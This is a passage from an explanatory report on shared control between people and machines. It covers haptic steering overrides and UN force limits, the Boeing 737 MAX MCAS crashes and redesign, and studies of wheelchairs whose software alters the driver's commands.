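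The machine can instead yield once the push passes a threshold. In the Delft study's traded control, any torque above 0.2 Nm cut the automation's authority to zero. Once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for more than a second, the automation gradually took over again. On a 19-centimetre wheel, 0.2 Nm is about 1 newton at the rim, the weight of a small apple. Almost anyone could override the automation with that little force, but they could also do so by accident. The automation's return is also a problem, because a driver who relaxes, thinking it has yielded for good, may find it steering again a second later. Several participants disliked the effort of readjusting after abrupt takeovers.

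A threshold can better reflect what the driver means. Abbink, Mulder and Boer describe a design based on horse riding, in which the automation has most of the authority while the reins are "loose" and the pilot takes over by keeping up a firm input, so a single jolt does not count as an objection. They also helped to develop a lane-keeping system that switches its preferred path to the next lane when the driver pushes hard enough and the surroundings allow it. To the driver, this felt like pushing the car over a small hill. Drivers who signalled their intention with the turn indicator needed less force.

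In *Haptic guidance on demand*, Smisek, Mugge and colleagues (2017) let people set the machine's authority by how tightly they gripped the control. People squeeze harder when a task gets difficult and they want more help, but also when the guidance is wrong and they want less. The researchers therefore built one version in which a tighter grip stiffened the guidance and another in which a tighter grip weakened it.

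A simplified form of their model shows why neither version is always best. Let p be the combined stiffness of the person's arm and their corrections by eye, and k the stiffness of the guidance. If the guidance aims at an angle that is wrong by d, and an outside torque F pushes in the same direction, the control settles away from the correct angle by:

error = (k × d + F) / (p + k)

In this example, p is 5 Nm per radian, an invented value. If the guidance is wrong by 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) and there is no outside push, the error is 0.15 radians with strong guidance (k = 5) and about 0.03 with weak guidance (k = 0.5). If the guidance is right but something like a gust of wind pushes with 0.1 Nm, the error is 0.010 radians with strong guidance and 0.018 with weak guidance, so strong guidance helps the person in this case.

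Eight employees of the European Space Agency tested both versions with a small hand-held lever, which they used to keep a dot on a winding track. When the guidance was wrong, they steered with 4.8 newtons less force on average if a tighter grip weakened it than if it stayed strong. They still strayed further from the track than with guidance that was always weak. When an outside force pushed the lever and the guidance was right, their grip still weakened the guidance when it could have helped.

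The participants had practised and knew which kind of disturbance to expect in each trial. A driver on a real road would not know, and people clench the wheel when frightened as well as when they object. A squeeze also shows only that the driver wants the machine to let go, so they still have to steer to show where they want to go.

None of these systems retains any information about a dispute once it is over. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, including Anca Dragan, 2021) argues that people often push a robot on purpose because it is doing the task wrongly, yet most robots treat the push as a disturbance and return to their original behaviour when the person lets go. The robots in the paper treat the push as evidence of what the person wants. This reverses the roles in Dragan's work on legible motion, in which a person infers the robot's goal from its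 movement.

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug over a laptop, and its software assigns equal probability to two preferences the person might have, the shortest path or a path that avoids the laptop. The person pushes the arm aside. If someone who wants to protect the laptop is eight times as likely to push this way, the probability of that preference rises from 0.5 to about 0.89 (these numbers are invented). The arm can then avoid the laptop on its next trip without another push. People push imprecisely and may, for example, lower the arm a little while moving it sideways, so Losey and colleagues also try to limit what the robot learns by mistake. They report that learning from pushes improved both task performance and people's satisfaction.

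*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) goes further by having the robot consider several pushes together, since one correction may make sense only once the next is known. But the robot, like the driver, can't tell from a push alone why it was made. If a driver swerves left around a pothole, for example, the car could learn to keep left on every road.

The four responses also have different results when the driver is wrong, for instance when they steer towards a lane with a motorcycle in the blind spot.

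| The machine's response | What the driver has to do | When the driver relaxes | If the driver is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps resisting | Push throughout the dispute | The wheel moves back to the machine's angle | The pull still warns against the move |
| Yields past a threshold | Push past the threshold | The machine gradually takes over again | Nothing opposes the move |
| Weakens as the grip tightens | Squeeze and steer | The guidance regains its strength | A faint pull remains |
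| Learns from the push | Push until the behaviour changes | The new behaviour continues | The machine may repeat the driver's mistake |

When either the driver or the car might be wrong, resistance weak enough for the driver to overpower in time is the safest of these. Learning is better suited to matters of taste, such as how closely to follow a bend, than to disputes about danger.

### The legal limit on force

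Under United Nations vehicle regulations, a driver should need no more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of 5 kilograms, to override automated steering. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), applies this limit to systems that assist with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), on steering equipment, applies it to automatic lane changes that the driver starts with the indicator and to emergency steering. A further revision of Regulation 79, UNECE's *UN R79* (2026), which would extend the rules to self-driving vehicles, went forward for a vote in June 2026. It does not list the paragraphs containing those two limits for amendment. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists later series of amendments to Regulation 171, so the text that applies to a car depends on the series under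 which it was approved.

The legal maximum of 50 newtons, applied at the rim of a wheel with a 19-centimetre radius, produces a torque of 9.5 Nm. A spring with a stiffness of 0.5 Nm per degree would produce that torque when the driver and the automation disagree by 19 degrees. The legal maximum is nearly fifty times the force that made the Delft automation yield.

The numerical limit replaced vaguer wording in an early draft, which told manufacturers to suppress "excessive steering torque", according to OICA's *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016). OICA, the international association of car manufacturers, asked for objective thresholds. It later reported a bench test of 50 newtons, run with the parts suppliers' association CLEPA, in which all the participants agreed that they could easily handle the force. This is weak evidence for a rule that covers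 every driver, because it comes from the industry that has to meet the limit, and a bench test does not involve surprise or fatigue.

The limit applies even when the car is protecting someone else. Regulation 79 allows emergency steering to return a car to its lane when the driver starts to move into another vehicle's path, but a driver who pushes with 50 newtons must still be able to override it. Slavkovik and colleagues, by contrast, would not let a user overrule a refusal that protects other people. Letting the driver override the car is perhaps sensible, since the sensors may be wrong.

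The rules also require cars to announce some refusals. If the driver signals for an automatic lane change and the car calls it off, Regulation 79 requires a visual warning together with a sound or a haptic signal. The car must refuse the lane change if a vehicle approaching from behind would have to brake too hard, which the regulation defines with a formula. For a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour and another approaching at 130, the critical distance is about 43 metres. The car must also call off the lane change if it loses sight of the lane markings, which makes it incapable of the manoeuvre, or if the driver is not holding the wheel, which the driver can correct by taking hold of it. The regulation requires the car to show that it has cancelled the lane change but not why, and the driver can still change lanes by hand in every case.

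## The Boeing 737 MAX: an automatic correction that pilots could not identify

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed soon after take-off. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots were trying to climb. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 hit a field, killing all 157.

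The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed, whereas most drivers who feel the steering wheel pull know that their car has lane-keeping software. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS, according to the Indonesian investigators' final report, quoted in The Phnom Penh Post.

MCAS is only a partial match for a robot that refuses an order. It was reacting to a false sensor reading, not deciding against what the pilots wanted, and would have done the same whatever they had asked for. But the pilots still experienced an override, because the nose went down when they pulled to raise it.

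### What MCAS was for

A pilot raises or lowers an airliner's nose with the control column, which moves hinged surfaces on the tail called elevators. The elevators are attached to a small wing, the horizontal stabiliser, which an electric motor can tilt. Pilots tilt it, or "trim" the aircraft, to hold a steady climb without pulling on the column. If the stabiliser tilts the wrong way, they have to keep pulling, and if it tilts far enough, the elevators cannot make up for it.

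The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. According to a review by the US regulator, the FAA (2020), these engines made the column feel lighter than regulations allow in some unusual situations, such as close to a stall. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Boeing had MCAS tilt the stabiliser nose-down in these situations so that pilots would have to pull harder.

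MCAS was partly a haptic system, since its purpose was to change how the control column felt. But Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like the older 737s, so pilots were supposed to feel normal handling rather than a signal that the software was acting.

### One sensor and a repeating command

The original system worked as follows:

1. MCAS could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.
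2. It took the angle of attack from just one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the angle was above a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees. The full movement took about nine seconds.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels.
4. Releasing those switches reset MCAS. If the angle still appeared too high five seconds later, MCAS tilted the stabiliser again, starting from wherever it then was.

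In a real near-stall, the angle of attack falls as the nose drops, and MCAS then returns the stabiliser to its earlier position. With a faulty sensor, the reading may never fall. Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees nose-down each time it activates, and the pilots reverse only 2 degrees. After five rounds, the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees further nose-down than when they started.

On both flights, the captain's sensor read far too high. It differed from the other sensor by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

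### What the pilots saw, heard and felt

The false reading caused confusion before MCAS first acted. As the Lion Air aircraft lifted its nose from the runway, the captain's column began to vibrate, warning of a stall. His airspeed and altitude readings were also wrong, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct them. At one point the captain's altimeter showed 790 feet and the first officer's showed 1,040. The first officer asked an air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude, which radar showed as 900 feet. The official timeline is in the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, and Albright (2019) reproduces much of it.

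Later, an automatic voice warned that the airspeed was low, while the controller reported a ground speed of 322 knots. Then the markings for "too slow" and "too fast" met on the captain's display, so it showed no safe speed.

When MCAS acted, the nose dropped and the column became harder to hold back. The pilots could also see the trim wheels, two large wheels between the seats, turning with the stabiliser. But a turning wheel alone did not show that anything was wrong, because the wheels also turn by themselves in ordinary flight, when an older system called Speed Trim adjusts the stabiliser as the airspeed changes. On the Lion Air flight, the stabiliser made several automatic nose-down movements of a second or two while the flaps were extended and MCAS could not act.

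Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement from the trim wheels, the flight path or the force on the column. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But as the NTSB points out, the test did not include the vibrating column or the disagreeing instruments that a faulty sensor would also cause. The accident crews had to pick out the movement from several other warnings.

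### A trained signal and an unexplained force

The device that vibrates the column is called a stick shaker. Pilots learn one fixed meaning for the vibration: the aircraft is close to a stall, and they should lower the nose. The vibration is hard to miss or to mistake for a mechanical fault. The device doesn't steer the aircraft, so the response is left to the pilot.

The extra force caused by MCAS had no such meaning. Even a pilot who realised that the stabiliser was out of position could not tell from the force what had moved it.

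On both flights, however, the shaker gave a false stall warning. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau, says the Ethiopian captain lowered the nose from 15 degrees to 7 or 8 after the shaker started. That fits the trained response to a stall warning, although a guidance bar on his display had also dropped. A false signal can mislead people more when it is clear than when it is vague. The shaker also made MCAS look more reasonable, since a stall warning calls for lowering the nose, which is what MCAS was doing. The shaking continued for most of both flights, on the same column through which the captain felt the force from MCAS.

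### Pulling, trimming and cutting the power

A pilot's natural objection to a dropping nose is to pull back on the control column. On a 737, pulling the column back far enough trips a switch that stops other automatic nose-down trim. MCAS bypassed this switch. Boeing had little choice if MCAS was to work, because pilots are often pulling back as an aircraft approaches a stall, and the switch would have disabled MCAS just when it was needed. But as a result, pilots could not stop the stabiliser by pulling back, however hard they pulled.

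The electric trim switches stopped MCAS only briefly. The Lion Air captain reversed its stabiliser movements more than 20 times in about six minutes. Without his corrections, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser only once while the reading stayed high, but each time he released the trim switch, he unknowingly allowed it to act again. He then handed control to the first officer, as Anchorage Daily News (2019) reports, and the pilots did not fully reverse the last few movements. In the final seconds they were pulling on the control column with a force of up to 100 pounds, according to Fortune (2018).

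Two cutout switches between the seats could stop MCAS completely by disconnecting the trim motor. A different crew had used them on the aircraft's previous flight, which had the same sensor fault and shaking control column. After several nose-down movements, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain disconnected the motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return almost at once, and disconnected it again. He could tell from this that the trim system was responsible, but not what was commanding it. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. According to the NTSB, the captain told an engineer about the disagreeing instruments and a warning light, but its account does not mention him reporting the trim problem.

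The cutout switches also disconnect the pilots' own electric trim, so the stabiliser's position when they use the switches matters. The table shows what happened on the Ethiopian flight, with times and positions from the EAIB report. Lower numbers mean further nose-down, and the stabiliser was at 4.6 units before MCAS first acted.

| Time since MCAS first acted | Event | Stabiliser position afterwards |
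|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | MCAS acts for 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 14 seconds | The captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 22 seconds | MCAS acts again, until the captain trims against it | 2.3 |
| 38 seconds | The crew disconnect the trim motor | 2.3 |
| 43 seconds | MCAS commands a third movement, without effect | 2.3 |
| 3 minutes 11 seconds | The motor is connected again and the crew trim briefly | 2.3 |
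| 3 minutes 21 seconds | MCAS acts for 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 3 minutes 44 seconds | The recordings end | |

The crew found the right switches within 38 seconds, but the stabiliser was still far out of position. While the motor was disconnected, they pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (about 420 newtons), more than eight times the UN limit for overriding a car's steering. The FAA had assumed in its guidance that pilots would immediately trim away such forces.

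The first officer tried to trim by hand and said it was not working. The aircraft was flying faster than its maximum operating speed, and the FAA has since added a note to the checklists that slowing down makes manual trimming easier. The crew probably reconnected the motor to get their electric trim back, but this also allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser again. In the dive that followed, they pulled with up to 110 pounds of force according to the EAIB report's summary, or 180 according to its main text.

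### The four questions in the cockpit

The pilots noticed the nose dropping and the heavy column, but they were slower to recognize that the trim system was the cause. The crew that landed safely identified it only after the nose had dropped several times.

The pilots had little reason to think the movement was a deliberate correction. Both accident crews told air traffic control that they had a flight control problem. Unlike in the wheelchair example, the right response here was the procedure for a fault, the "runaway stabiliser" checklist, which told pilots to use the cutout switches. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway, but MCAS stopped whenever they trimmed against it, which could make it seem that they had solved the problem.

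Neither crew appears to have worked out why the stabiliser was moving. While MCAS kept acting, the Lion Air first officer was reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the captain asked a flight attendant to fetch an engineer to the cockpit. About a minute before the Ethiopian crash, the captain and first officer checked their stored warnings and read out "Left Alpha Vane". The warning named the faulty sensor but did not link it to the stabiliser.

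The Ethiopian crew should have known more than the Lion Air crew did. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described how a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim. It told pilots to disconnect the trim motor and leave it disconnected for the rest of the flight. The airline's records show that it had made the change. The crew disconnected the motor but could not leave it disconnected while the control column was so heavy.

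Pulling back on the control column did not stop the automatic stabiliser movement, and trimming stopped it only for a few seconds. The cutout switches stopped it but also disabled the electric trim that the pilots needed to move the stabiliser back. Once repeated commands had moved the stabiliser far enough, the elevators could no longer counter it. This went against the guideline for haptic shared control that the human should always remain in control.

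### Other causes of the crashes

A clearer signal would not have fixed the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, which a repair shop had miscalibrated without anyone catching the error. The Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). According to the Anchorage Daily News, it also cites poor crew coordination and the first officer's unfamiliarity with procedures.

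Investigators disagree about how much weight to give the pilots' actions in the Ethiopian crash. The EAIB named one probable cause, the repeated MCAS commands set off by the false reading. The NTSB argued that the crew's handling of the emergency was also a cause, according to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*.

A US government inspector's report, described by AIN (2020), found that the FAA had also paid little attention to MCAS before the crashes because Boeing had presented it as a change to the existing Speed Trim system that would act only in limited conditions.

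After the Lion Air crash, the FAA took the safe landing on the aircraft's previous flight as evidence that an average crew could handle the failure without knowing about MCAS. The Ethiopian crash strongly suggests that this was too optimistic. Three flights are too few to show how often crews would cope, but the safe landing shows that pilots could save the aircraft without understanding why it was resisting them, if they stopped the trim motor in time.

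### The redesign approved in 2020

The FAA approved a redesign in November 2020, and the agency's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced its 2018 emergency order. The table lists the main changes and the question each one addresses.

| Change | Effect | Question addressed |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors | If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS and Speed Trim switch off for the rest of the flight and a warning light comes on | Mainly none, because it prevents the false correction; the light helps pilots notice that the system is off |
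| MCAS acts once per high-angle event | Using the trim switches no longer allows it to start afresh | Can they push back? |
| MCAS has a limit on total movement | Pilots can always keep the aircraft level with the column alone | Can they push back? |
| Every aircraft shows a message when the sensors disagree | Pilots learn that an angle-of-attack reading may be false | Can they tell why? |
| Checklists cover more situations | The runaway checklist now includes movement that is not continuous but does not suit the flight conditions | Do they recognise the problem, and can they push back? |
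| Pilots receive training on MCAS | They know that software may move the stabiliser, and when | Do they see that it is deliberate, and can they tell why? |
| The two flight computers check each other | They shut down faulty trim commands without waiting for the pilots | None, because the pilots need not respond |

The message about disagreeing sensors had existed before, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

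Most of the engineering changes make a false correction less likely or easier to overcome, but do little to help pilots recognise one while it is happening. The FAA notes that a normal MCAS activation looks and feels the same in the cockpit as before, so pilots still depend on their training to identify it. Pulling back on the control column still does not stop MCAS from trimming nose-down, but with the new limit it is now enough to keep the aircraft level.

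## Wheelchairs that alter the driver's command

The 737 MAX pilots could feel the control column getting heavier, but a powered wheelchair's joystick usually feels the same whether or not the chair is following the command. Unless the joystick has motors that push back against the hand, the driver can tell only from how the chair moves.

### Blending two commands

In most shared-control wheelchairs, the blending is linear:

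u = (1 − α) × user + α × controller

Here u is the command that reaches the motors and α is the controller's weight. Suppose the woman in the wheelchair pushes the joystick all the way forward, which commands 1.0 metre per second. The controller has detected people nearby and sets its own command to 0. If α is 0.8, the chair moves at 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 metres per second.

A battery too weak to drive the chair faster than a fifth of its normal speed would produce the same crawl. Moving the joystick would not help her tell the two causes apart, because pushing it halfway gives 0.1 metres per second in both cases. She would have to wait for the people to leave and see whether the chair speeds up. She also can't insist by pushing harder, because the joystick is already fully forward.

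The chair may also change how much weight it gives the driver's command without her knowing. Robohub's *Shared control for wheelchairs* describes a chair that weights the user's and the robot's commands by how efficient each is at the task. The same push on the stick can then have different effects in different places. Engineers use the term "mode confusion" when the help a user gets differs from what she expected.

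Blending can even produce a movement that neither the driver nor the controller commanded. If the driver steers left around a pillar straight ahead and the controller steers right, an equal mix of the two commands sends the chair into the pillar. Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues point out that linear blending does not guarantee safety even in theory. They instead use probabilistic shared control, which treats both commands as uncertain. *Shared control for wheelchair interfaces*, a summary of Ezeh's thesis, explains that the chair takes the velocity that is most probable when the software considers both commands together.

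In an invented example, the software reads the joystick and assigns a probability of 0.6 to going left, 0.3 to straight on and 0.1 to right. The path planner assigns the same three directions 0.40, 0.01 and 0.59. Multiplying each pair gives 0.24 for left, 0.003 for straight on and 0.059 for right. Left has the highest product, so the chair goes left, as the driver wanted.

In a simulation, Ezeh and colleagues found that both methods reduced collisions by similar amounts, but the probabilistic one worked better for people steering with a sip-and-puff device, operated by breathing into a tube. A further comparison by the group, *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017), found the probabilistic method safer, particularly for novices. These results don't show whether drivers understood what the chair was doing.

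### Inferring where the driver is going

Software can also work out where the driver wants to go and help her get there. Carlson and Demiris, in *Collaborative Control for a Robotic Wheelchair*, gave their software a list of possible destinations. Ten times a second, it calculates its confidence in each one from the chair's distance and heading:

confidence = exp(−distance) × exp(−(2/π) × heading error)

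The heading error is the angle in radians between the way the chair is facing and the direction of the destination, and distance is in metres. A doorway 1 metre straight ahead scores 0.37. The score drops to 0.22 if the chair faces 45 degrees to one side, and to 0.19 at 60 degrees. If no destination scores at least 0.2, the software gives no help. Otherwise it picks the highest-scoring destination, plans a safe path there, and blends its own command with the driver's, using the destination's confidence score as α.

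The driver still controls the speed, but only along the software's path. The software multiplies the blended command by how far she pushes the stick and by the cosine of the angle between her direction and its own. If she pushes the stick all the way but 60 degrees off the path, the chair moves at half speed, and at 90 degrees it stops. So if she changes her mind about the doorway and steers away from it, the chair slows down. Slowing down keeps the disagreement from causing a crash, but she could easily mistake it for a fault. To steer for herself again, she can back away along the path until the confidence falls below 0.2.

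If the driver wants to pull up to a table, the wheelchair's response depends on whether the table is on its list of destinations. Carlson and Demiris suggest that the driver, a therapist or a family member could add places such as desks, and the software would then guide her to them. In their experiment the list contained only three doorways. A separate part of the software would treat an unlisted table as an obstacle. It would look for a safe direction within 45 degrees of the one she chose and slow the chair if it had to turn far. It checks only the area the chair will cover in the next tenth of a second, plus a margin that depends on speed, so she could probably get closer by creeping forward. A list may work well at home, but it is unlikely to include the tables in a café she has never visited.

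### Allowed and forbidden velocities

Researchers at INSA Rennes, a French engineering school, developed a method that needs no list of destinations. Each joystick position stands for a forward speed and a turning speed, so the software can treat it as a point on a graph of the two speeds. Morbidi, Devigne and colleagues (2022) explain in *Assistive Robotic Technologies for Next-Generation Smart Wheelchairs* that the software uses the measured distances to nearby obstacles to divide this graph into an allowed area and a forbidden one. The driver has full control unless her command falls in the forbidden area, in which case the software gradually corrects it.

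Suppose the chair forbids forward speeds above 0.5 metres per second because there is a wall ahead. It obeys a command for 0.4 but reduces a command for 0.9 to 0.5. Linear blending could have reduced both. The driver can also check for a weak battery by turning on the spot. If the chair turns as briskly as usual but moves slowly towards the wall, the battery is probably fine.

The method cannot distinguish a table the driver wants to reach from one she hasn't noticed. In *SWADAPT1*, a clinical trial of the system (Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues, 2021), the chair was set to stop about 15 centimetres from an obstacle straight ahead and to steer around one it approached at an angle. If she heads diagonally for a table, the chair might therefore take her past it. She can stop the chair at any time by letting go of the joystick, but this doesn't help her reach the table.

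INSA Rennes' *Smart power wheelchair* describes the assistance as a mode that the user selects on the chair's standard controls. She could presumably switch it off for the last 15 centimetres if she realised that it had stopped her. Leblong and colleagues included parking at a table in their hardest circuit, but they counted collisions only for the circuit as a whole, so their results don't show how well people parked.

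### Collisions, time and effort

Carlson and Demiris had people drive around an office and through three doorways, the narrowest with 10 centimetres of total clearance. They drove with one hand and pressed buttons with the other in response to flashes on a screen. Leblong and colleagues tested regular wheelchair users with neurological conditions on three circuits, three times with the assistance and three times without. Neither the drivers nor the therapists who counted collisions knew when the assistance was on.

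In *CoNav Chair*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a wheelchair that drives itself to a destination the user picks on a screen. The user can change its path with the joystick, and the software gives their input more weight the more often they use it. Participants drove along a 25-metre stretch of corridor, past whiteboards and two inflatable figures, in manual, autonomous and shared-control modes.

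*Enabling Shared-Control for A Riding Ballbot System* (Chen, Mansouri and colleagues, 2024) describes a seat that balances on a ball and that the rider steers by leaning. Participants rode it between cardboard boxes on two courses. The researchers gave each light touch 1 point, each box pushed out of place 3, and each collision that ended the run 9.

| Study | Who took part | Collisions without help | Collisions with help | Average time without and with help |
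|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and Demiris | 21 non-disabled people (and one wheelchair user, tested separately) | 76% of the 21 had at least one | One in total, caused by a broken front wheel | 32.6 and 36.3 seconds |
| Leblong and colleagues, hardest circuit | 23 regular powered-wheelchair users | 2.0 per person | 0.65 per person | 173.5 and 178.8 seconds |
| Xu and colleagues | 21 non-disabled people | 27 in total | 18 in total | 92.1 and 72.5 seconds |
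| Chen and colleagues | 10 manual wheelchair users and 10 non-disabled people | Average score of 2.5 | Average score of 0.9 | 25.9 seconds for both |

The evidence from the CoNav chair is the weakest. The difference between 27 and 18 collisions was not statistically significant (p = 0.126). Xu and colleagues say in their summary that shared control led to significantly fewer collisions, but this is true only compared with the autonomous mode, in which the chair had 158. All participants also drove manually first and used shared control last, when they had had more practice.

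Results in the French trial also varied between drivers. On the hardest circuit, 11 of the 23 drivers had fewer collisions with the assistance, seven had the same number, and five had more. Some of this variation may be chance, but a driver who doesn't know that software is adjusting the steering might well overcorrect. According to the trial's summary, the assistance did not slow people down, but they were slower on two of the three circuits, by a small but statistically significant amount.

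In three of the studies, driving also took less effort. When going through doorways, Carlson and Demiris's participants reacted to the flashes in an average of 521 milliseconds with assistance and 706 without. Xu and colleagues' measure of joystick use fell from 61% to 14%. Chen and colleagues' riders reported less mental and physical demand, effort and frustration. Leblong and colleagues found no difference in workload.

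When driving takes less effort, a correction can be harder to notice. Carlson and Demiris tracked their participants' eyes and found that most spent more time looking at the screen when they had assistance. That helps someone who is searching supermarket shelves as she drives, but it also makes her less likely to see the chair leave the path she chose.

### Whether drivers understood the correction

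None of these four studies reports asking drivers to identify when or why the chair had changed their command. Chen and colleagues came closest by asking drivers how intuitive the shared control was, and the average rating was 3.55 out of 4. But the researchers had already explained how it worked, and the drivers had set the strength of the resistance themselves during about half an hour of training.

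The ballbot's interventions are easier to notice and contest than those of a blended joystick. The ballbot would lose its balance if it simply braked, so it slows down by tilting against the rider's lean. The rider feels this through the seat, which the researchers say helps to convey what the shared control is doing. An alarm also gets louder as a collision becomes more likely. The system opposes movement towards an obstacle but never pushes the rider away from one, and a rider who disagrees can lean further to force the machine forward. The study did not test whether riders could tell the resistance from a fault in the balancing system.

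Participants in the study by Leblong and colleagues did not know when the assistance was on, so the researchers could have tested whether drivers noticed it by asking them to guess after each run. They report only that satisfaction and ease of use were about the same with the assistance on or off. The drivers may not have noticed the corrections, or may have noticed them and not minded.

Several people who tried the CoNav chair complained that it responded late to the joystick. One thought the system was slow and pushed the stick more to correct the direction. Others overcorrected, and the chair jerked. Xu and colleagues blame the delay mainly on the wheelchair's hardware, but someone in the seat could not tell whether the hardware was slow or the software was overruling them. Since the software gives more weight to people who use the joystick more often, their repeated corrections may have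 made the jerks worse.

In *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, Loke, Goh and colleagues tested LUCI, a commercial add-on that limits a wheelchair's speed near obstacles and drops, both alone and with their own software, REACT. When LUCI would slow the chair substantially, REACT compares 21 directions within a 120-degree cone around the driver's chosen direction and steers towards a safer one close to the original. Four powered-wheelchair users took part over several visits, though one completed only one driving session.

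The researchers measured the disagreement between the driver's command and the one the software passed to the chair. Even with no assistance, the two differed by about 6 degrees in direction and 11% in size, because the equipment is imprecise. Corrections smaller than that would probably be indistinguishable from the chair's ordinary behaviour. Assistance generally increased the disagreement. The three people who completed all the sessions still mostly felt very comfortable with the assistance, so disagreement is a poor measure of whether a driver objects.

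Two participants said they understood the assistance better as they used it, and they began to change how they drove to take advantage of it. One of them, a man with cerebral palsy and impaired vision and hearing, rated his performance highest with LUCI and REACT together but thought he would be less likely to use the combination in everyday life. The researchers suspect that frequent changes of direction disoriented him. On his last visit, he preferred a gentler setting that redirected him less.

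### Showing the driver what the software is doing

A display can show the driver that software has changed her command, so she doesn't have to work it out from the chair's movement. In *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance* (2018), Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris tried this with an augmented-reality headset, which adds graphics to the wearer's view. The graphics in this study and a follow-up showed the state of the shared control. If such a graphic appeared whenever the software slowed the chair, the driver would not have to wonder whether the battery was the cause.

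Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) note in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* that the headset studies did not compare pictures with other ways of informing the user. They made such a comparison using a robot arm instead of a wheelchair. The arm's software uses a camera and the user's joystick movements to work out which object the user wants, and blends its own command with the user's. Twenty-five people recruited on a university campus used the arm to shelve groceries and sort recycling.

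In one version, a screen showed a box around the object the software had picked. In another, it showed boxes around all the candidates, with the software's confidence in each. Two other versions gave the same information in speech. All versions used the same control software, which participants also tried without feedback.

With each of the four kinds of feedback, the software's guess matched the user's real target more of the time and changed less often during a trial than it did without feedback. There was no significant difference between the four. Users could see or hear what the software had inferred and adjust their joystick movements. These results are better evidence than a rating, but they show that people and software coordinated better, not that people could explain the robot's behaviour.

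More information did not reliably help. On the shelving task, 52% of participants preferred to see all the candidates and the confidence figures. On the more cluttered recycling task, only 16% preferred this full display, while 48% preferred the single box. Trust increased significantly only with the single box on the recycling task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. Participants said pictures helped them understand the robot's plan more than speech did.

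The display in this study shows which object the robot is heading for. That would help a user whose wheelchair is heading for the wrong doorway, but not the woman whose wheelchair is moving slowly across the room, because the software has changed only her speed. She needs to see the people the sensors have detected.

Morbidi and colleagues describe a display that comes closer to this, showing an all-round camera image of the wheelchair's surroundings with coloured markers for the distances to nearby obstacles. A driver could use it to find the obstacle that had probably slowed the chair, but the markers do not show how the software responded. Loke and colleagues' tablet shows whether REACT is on and which way it is steering, but not what it is avoiding. Neither display would be much use to a driver with very poor sight, who may need more help with obstacles than most.

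### Who should have the last word

One position is that the person in the chair should decide, because a machine that keeps overruling her takes away the independence it was meant to provide. Wheelchair users' preferences lend this some support. On the easier of the two ballbot courses, half of the ten wheelchair users preferred no shared control. On the harder course, half preferred the resistance without the alarm. More than half of the non-disabled riders wanted both the resistance and the alarm on both courses. The groups are small, but designers who ask only non-disabled volunteers may overestimate how much intervention wheelchair users want.

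None of the 21 people who drove the CoNav chair preferred its autonomous mode, though that mode also hit the most obstacles. Robohub reports that 30 people with cognitive and physical disabilities all completed a driving task with shared control at a rehabilitation hospital, but that losing control could be frustrating.

The opposing position is that the chair's designers and the clinicians who prescribe it have a duty to prevent injuries. Leblong and colleagues cite a survey in which 54.7% of 95 wheelchair users had had at least one accident in the previous three years. In another study they cite, 7.6% of the people affected by wheelchair accidents were people the wheelchairs had hit, so a driver who decides to take a risk may hurt others as well as herself.

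Clinicians can also refuse to prescribe a powered chair. Carlson and Demiris note that in some countries people must show that they can drive through doorways without a collision before they can have one. How, Wang and Mihailidis (2013), in *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments*, explain that people with these impairments may be denied a powered wheelchair because of safety concerns. Their system stops the chair before it hits an obstacle and plays spoken prompts to help the driver get around it. A driver who would otherwise have no powered chair may gain independence from one that sometimes overrides her.

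In Loke and colleagues' study, the benefit of giving up control depended on the driver. A man with cerebral palsy had 33 safety incidents without assistance, four with LUCI, and seven with LUCI and REACT. Clinicians scored his driving at 49 out of 100 without assistance, 84 with LUCI and 79 with both. Another man, who had motor neurone disease but drove well, had three incidents without assistance, three with LUCI and two with both, so he had little to gain from giving up control. On the last visit, two participants drove up a van ramp, which their carers usually did for them, and said they were confident doing so only with the assistance.

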